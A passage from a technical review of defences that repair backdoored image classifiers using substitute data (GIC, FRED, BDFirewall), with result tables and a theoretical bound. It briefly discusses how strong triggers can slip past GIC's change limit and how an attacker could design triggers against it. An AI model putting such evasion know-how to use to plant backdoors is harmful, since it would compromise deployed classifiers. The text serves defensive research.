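In the experiments, g adds a separate pattern to each image and can change each value by at most 0.1. The search starts from a blank pattern and takes 100 steps. GIC lowers the loss, whereas an adversarial attack using projected gradient descent raises it. The repairer can then run any ordinary repair method on the adjusted images with their original labels.

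GIC raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of six repairs and four kinds of data against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Plain fine-tuning with external images gained the most, from 76.4% to 85.1%. The next table gives results for FT-SAM with three kinds of trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. Wei and colleagues used external images for CIFAR-10 and synthetic ones for the other datasets.

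| Dataset and trigger | Without GIC | With GIC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 79.7 / 0.8 | 87.0 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 80.5 / 10.1 | 88.7 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, different for each input | 85.1 / 1.6 | 90.5 / 1.4 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 90.1 / 0.4 | 96.6 / 0.4 |
| Traffic signs, Blend | 88.4 / 0.8 | 92.0 / 1.4 |
| Traffic signs, different for each input | 93.4 / 0.9 | 96.0 / 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 15.4 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 0.1 |
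| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 18.6 / 0.2 | 43.1 / 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, different for each input | 22.0 / 2.0 | 45.0 / 1.6 |

On traffic signs, GIC recovers most of the lost accuracy for BadNets. Wei, Liu and Zha report 97.2% accuracy before repair for a network of the same design with the same attack, and GIC comes within one point of that. For Blend, they report 98.6% before repair, and GIC falls more than six points short. These comparisons are rough, because the networks may come from different training runs.

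The attack success rate also rose in 15 of the 24 combinations on CIFAR-10, though never by more than one point. It rose every time with FT-SAM, FST and SAU, but never with plain fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues expected some increase. If moving the weights further from their backdoored values helps to erase a backdoor, images that fit the network better should erase slightly less of it, because they move the weights less.

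### How much the theory guarantees

Wei and colleagues also argue that the adjusted images come to resemble the training data. Their proof concerns a network with two classes, in which a linear classifier W acts on a list of features φ(x). Suppose the network has the same confidence p in an adjusted image g(x) as in some training image x′, and no list of features is longer than M. Then

$$\|\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\|^2\;\le\;4M^2-\frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\Big(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^2$$

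The bound holds because equal confidence means equal scores, so the two feature vectors have the same component along W. They can differ only in their components perpendicular to W, and they are furthest apart when those components point in opposite directions.

With M = 10, ‖W‖ = 1 and p = 0.99, the bound on the distance is 17.8. Two vectors of length 10 can be at most 20 apart, so a confidence of 99% excludes very little. The bound becomes tight only when the confidence is near the highest value the network can produce. It also applies to any two images with equal confidence, so x′ could just as well be a poisoned training image.

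In the two-weight example, the classifier's score depends only on the first coordinate, so GIC with a limit of 0.1 changes the poor stand-in (1, −1) to (1.1, −1) and leaves the second coordinate, which caused the problem, unchanged. If the repair must preserve the new score of 1.1, the weights become about (0.38, −0.69), and the real input (1, 1) scores −0.31 and is still misclassified. A deep network responds to many more features, so GIC can correct more of them, but it can't correct differences that the network is insensitive to.

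Wei and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions and found that adjusted external images lay much closer to the training images. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier computes its output from those features. Any image it classifies confidently must have features typical of the class, even if the image itself has hardly changed. Adversarial examples show that small changes to an image can produce such features. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, GIC's limit on pixel changes is about three times the 8/255 allowed in the usual tests of adversarial robustness.

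GIC could improve accuracy even if the images became no more realistic, because lowering the loss on an image usually also makes its gradient smaller, which is the aim of FRED's model-perturbation loss. This would also explain why attack success often rose along with accuracy.

### Whether adjusting images to a backdoored network is safe

The faulty network guides GIC, so GIC could in principle put the trigger into the images. This is more likely for images of the attacker's class, because the trigger would raise the network's confidence in that class and GIC might add something like it. In an image of a stop sign, the trigger would lower the network's confidence in "stop sign", so GIC would move away from it.

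Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change to prevent this. The limit rules out a bold white square on a dark background, which needs changes close to 1, but not fainter triggers. At BackdoorBench's standard strength, Blend mixes 20% of the trigger picture into each image, so it changes each pixel value by at most 0.2. GIC's limit of 0.1 allows at least half of that change.

The results are more reassuring than this calculation. Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not have the characteristics of poisoned ones, even for attacks that alter images only slightly. Blend's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.5%. If GIC had put working triggers into the images of the attacker's class, the rate would probably have risen much more.

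However, these were standard attacks, and an attacker who expected GIC could design a trigger that its search finds easily. GIC is also less protected against this than FRED, because it can add any pattern within its size limit, whereas FRED can only select images that its generator can produce.

### Changing the data behind a generator

FRED trains its generator on borrowed data but never includes them in the substitute set. To test how closely the borrowed data must match the original data, Chen and colleagues trained generators on four datasets and used each one to repair a CIFAR-10 network with the trigger that differs for each input.

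They measured how far each dataset is from CIFAR-10 with the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance. This measure treats each dataset as a collection of labelled images and calculates the smallest total distance needed to move one collection onto the other. The distance between two images depends on how different they are and how different the images in their two classes are overall. Because the measure compares classes by their images, it works even when the datasets have no classes in common.

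| Generator's training data | Classes | Distance from CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 324 | 87% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 3,486 | 85% | 5% |
| Caltech-256 | 257 | 3,845 | 80% | 24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 4,068 | 89% | 2% |

Distance from CIFAR-10 did not predict how well the repair worked. Tiny-ImageNet was the furthest away, but it gave the highest accuracy and almost the lowest attack success rate. Caltech-256 was closer and did much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that its 30,609 images, the fewest of the four datasets, may have been too few to train the generator well. If so, a large and varied public dataset would be a better choice than a small one that looks slightly more like the original. The experiment covered only one attack and one target dataset, so it can't establish this as a rule.

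How a repairer uses borrowed data may matter more than which dataset they choose. When Chen and colleagues used STL-10 directly against the same kind of attack, with labels from the backdoored network, accuracy fell to 11%. When they trained a generator on STL-10 and searched it for images of each class, accuracy was 85% with FRED and 84% with GMI, which lacks FRED's stability terms. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching by class, which avoids missing classes and wrong labels.

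All four datasets contain colour photographs of everyday things. The substitute data would differ more from the original if the network were built for medical scans, because a generator trained on photographs of animals and cars would learn little about the inside of a chest. GMI's success with X-rays does not show whether such a network could be repaired with everyday photographs, because its generator was trained on other chest X-rays and the experiment did not test a repair.

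### Cleaning the inputs with mismatched data

The same question arises when a defender leaves the weights alone and cleans each input, as users of a hosted network must. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, present a defence of this kind that doesn't query the network at all. It processes every image in three steps:

1. One network marks regions that do not fit their surroundings, such as a pasted square, and another fills them in.
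2. A third network looks for a pattern blended over the whole image. It treats the ordinary content of the picture as noise, reconstructs whatever remains, and BDFirewall subtracts the result from the image.
3. BDFirewall adds light noise to break up very faint triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model in 20 steps.

Li, Zhu and colleagues train the cleaning networks on a surrogate dataset to which they add artificial triggers. In the main test on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the surrogate was CIFAR-10 itself. They then replaced it with CIFAR-100, which has different classes but images of the same size and general appearance. Wei and colleagues' external set instead kept the classes and changed the appearance. The table gives percentages averaged over eleven attacks. The middle column is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigned to their true class.

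| Surrogate data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0 | 2.4 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 3.6 |

The mismatch harmed accuracy more than it harmed the removal of the backdoor, as in most of Wei and colleagues' tests. The clean accuracy lost through the defence more than doubled, from 4.3 points with matching data to 9.6 with CIFAR-100, though Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as acceptable.

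The average attack success rate rose only slightly, but it rose more for some triggers. The rate went from 2.0% to 8.4% for the sine-wave pattern and from 4.4% to 7.8% for the smooth low-frequency pattern, while the rate for pasted squares hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.6%. Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute the increases to the second step, which needs information about ordinary pictures to separate them from a blended pattern. With unfamiliar pictures, this step may leave part of the trigger in the image or remove part of the picture along with the trigger. BDFirewall cleans every input, so the loss of accuracy affects ordinary images even if the hosted network has no backdoor.
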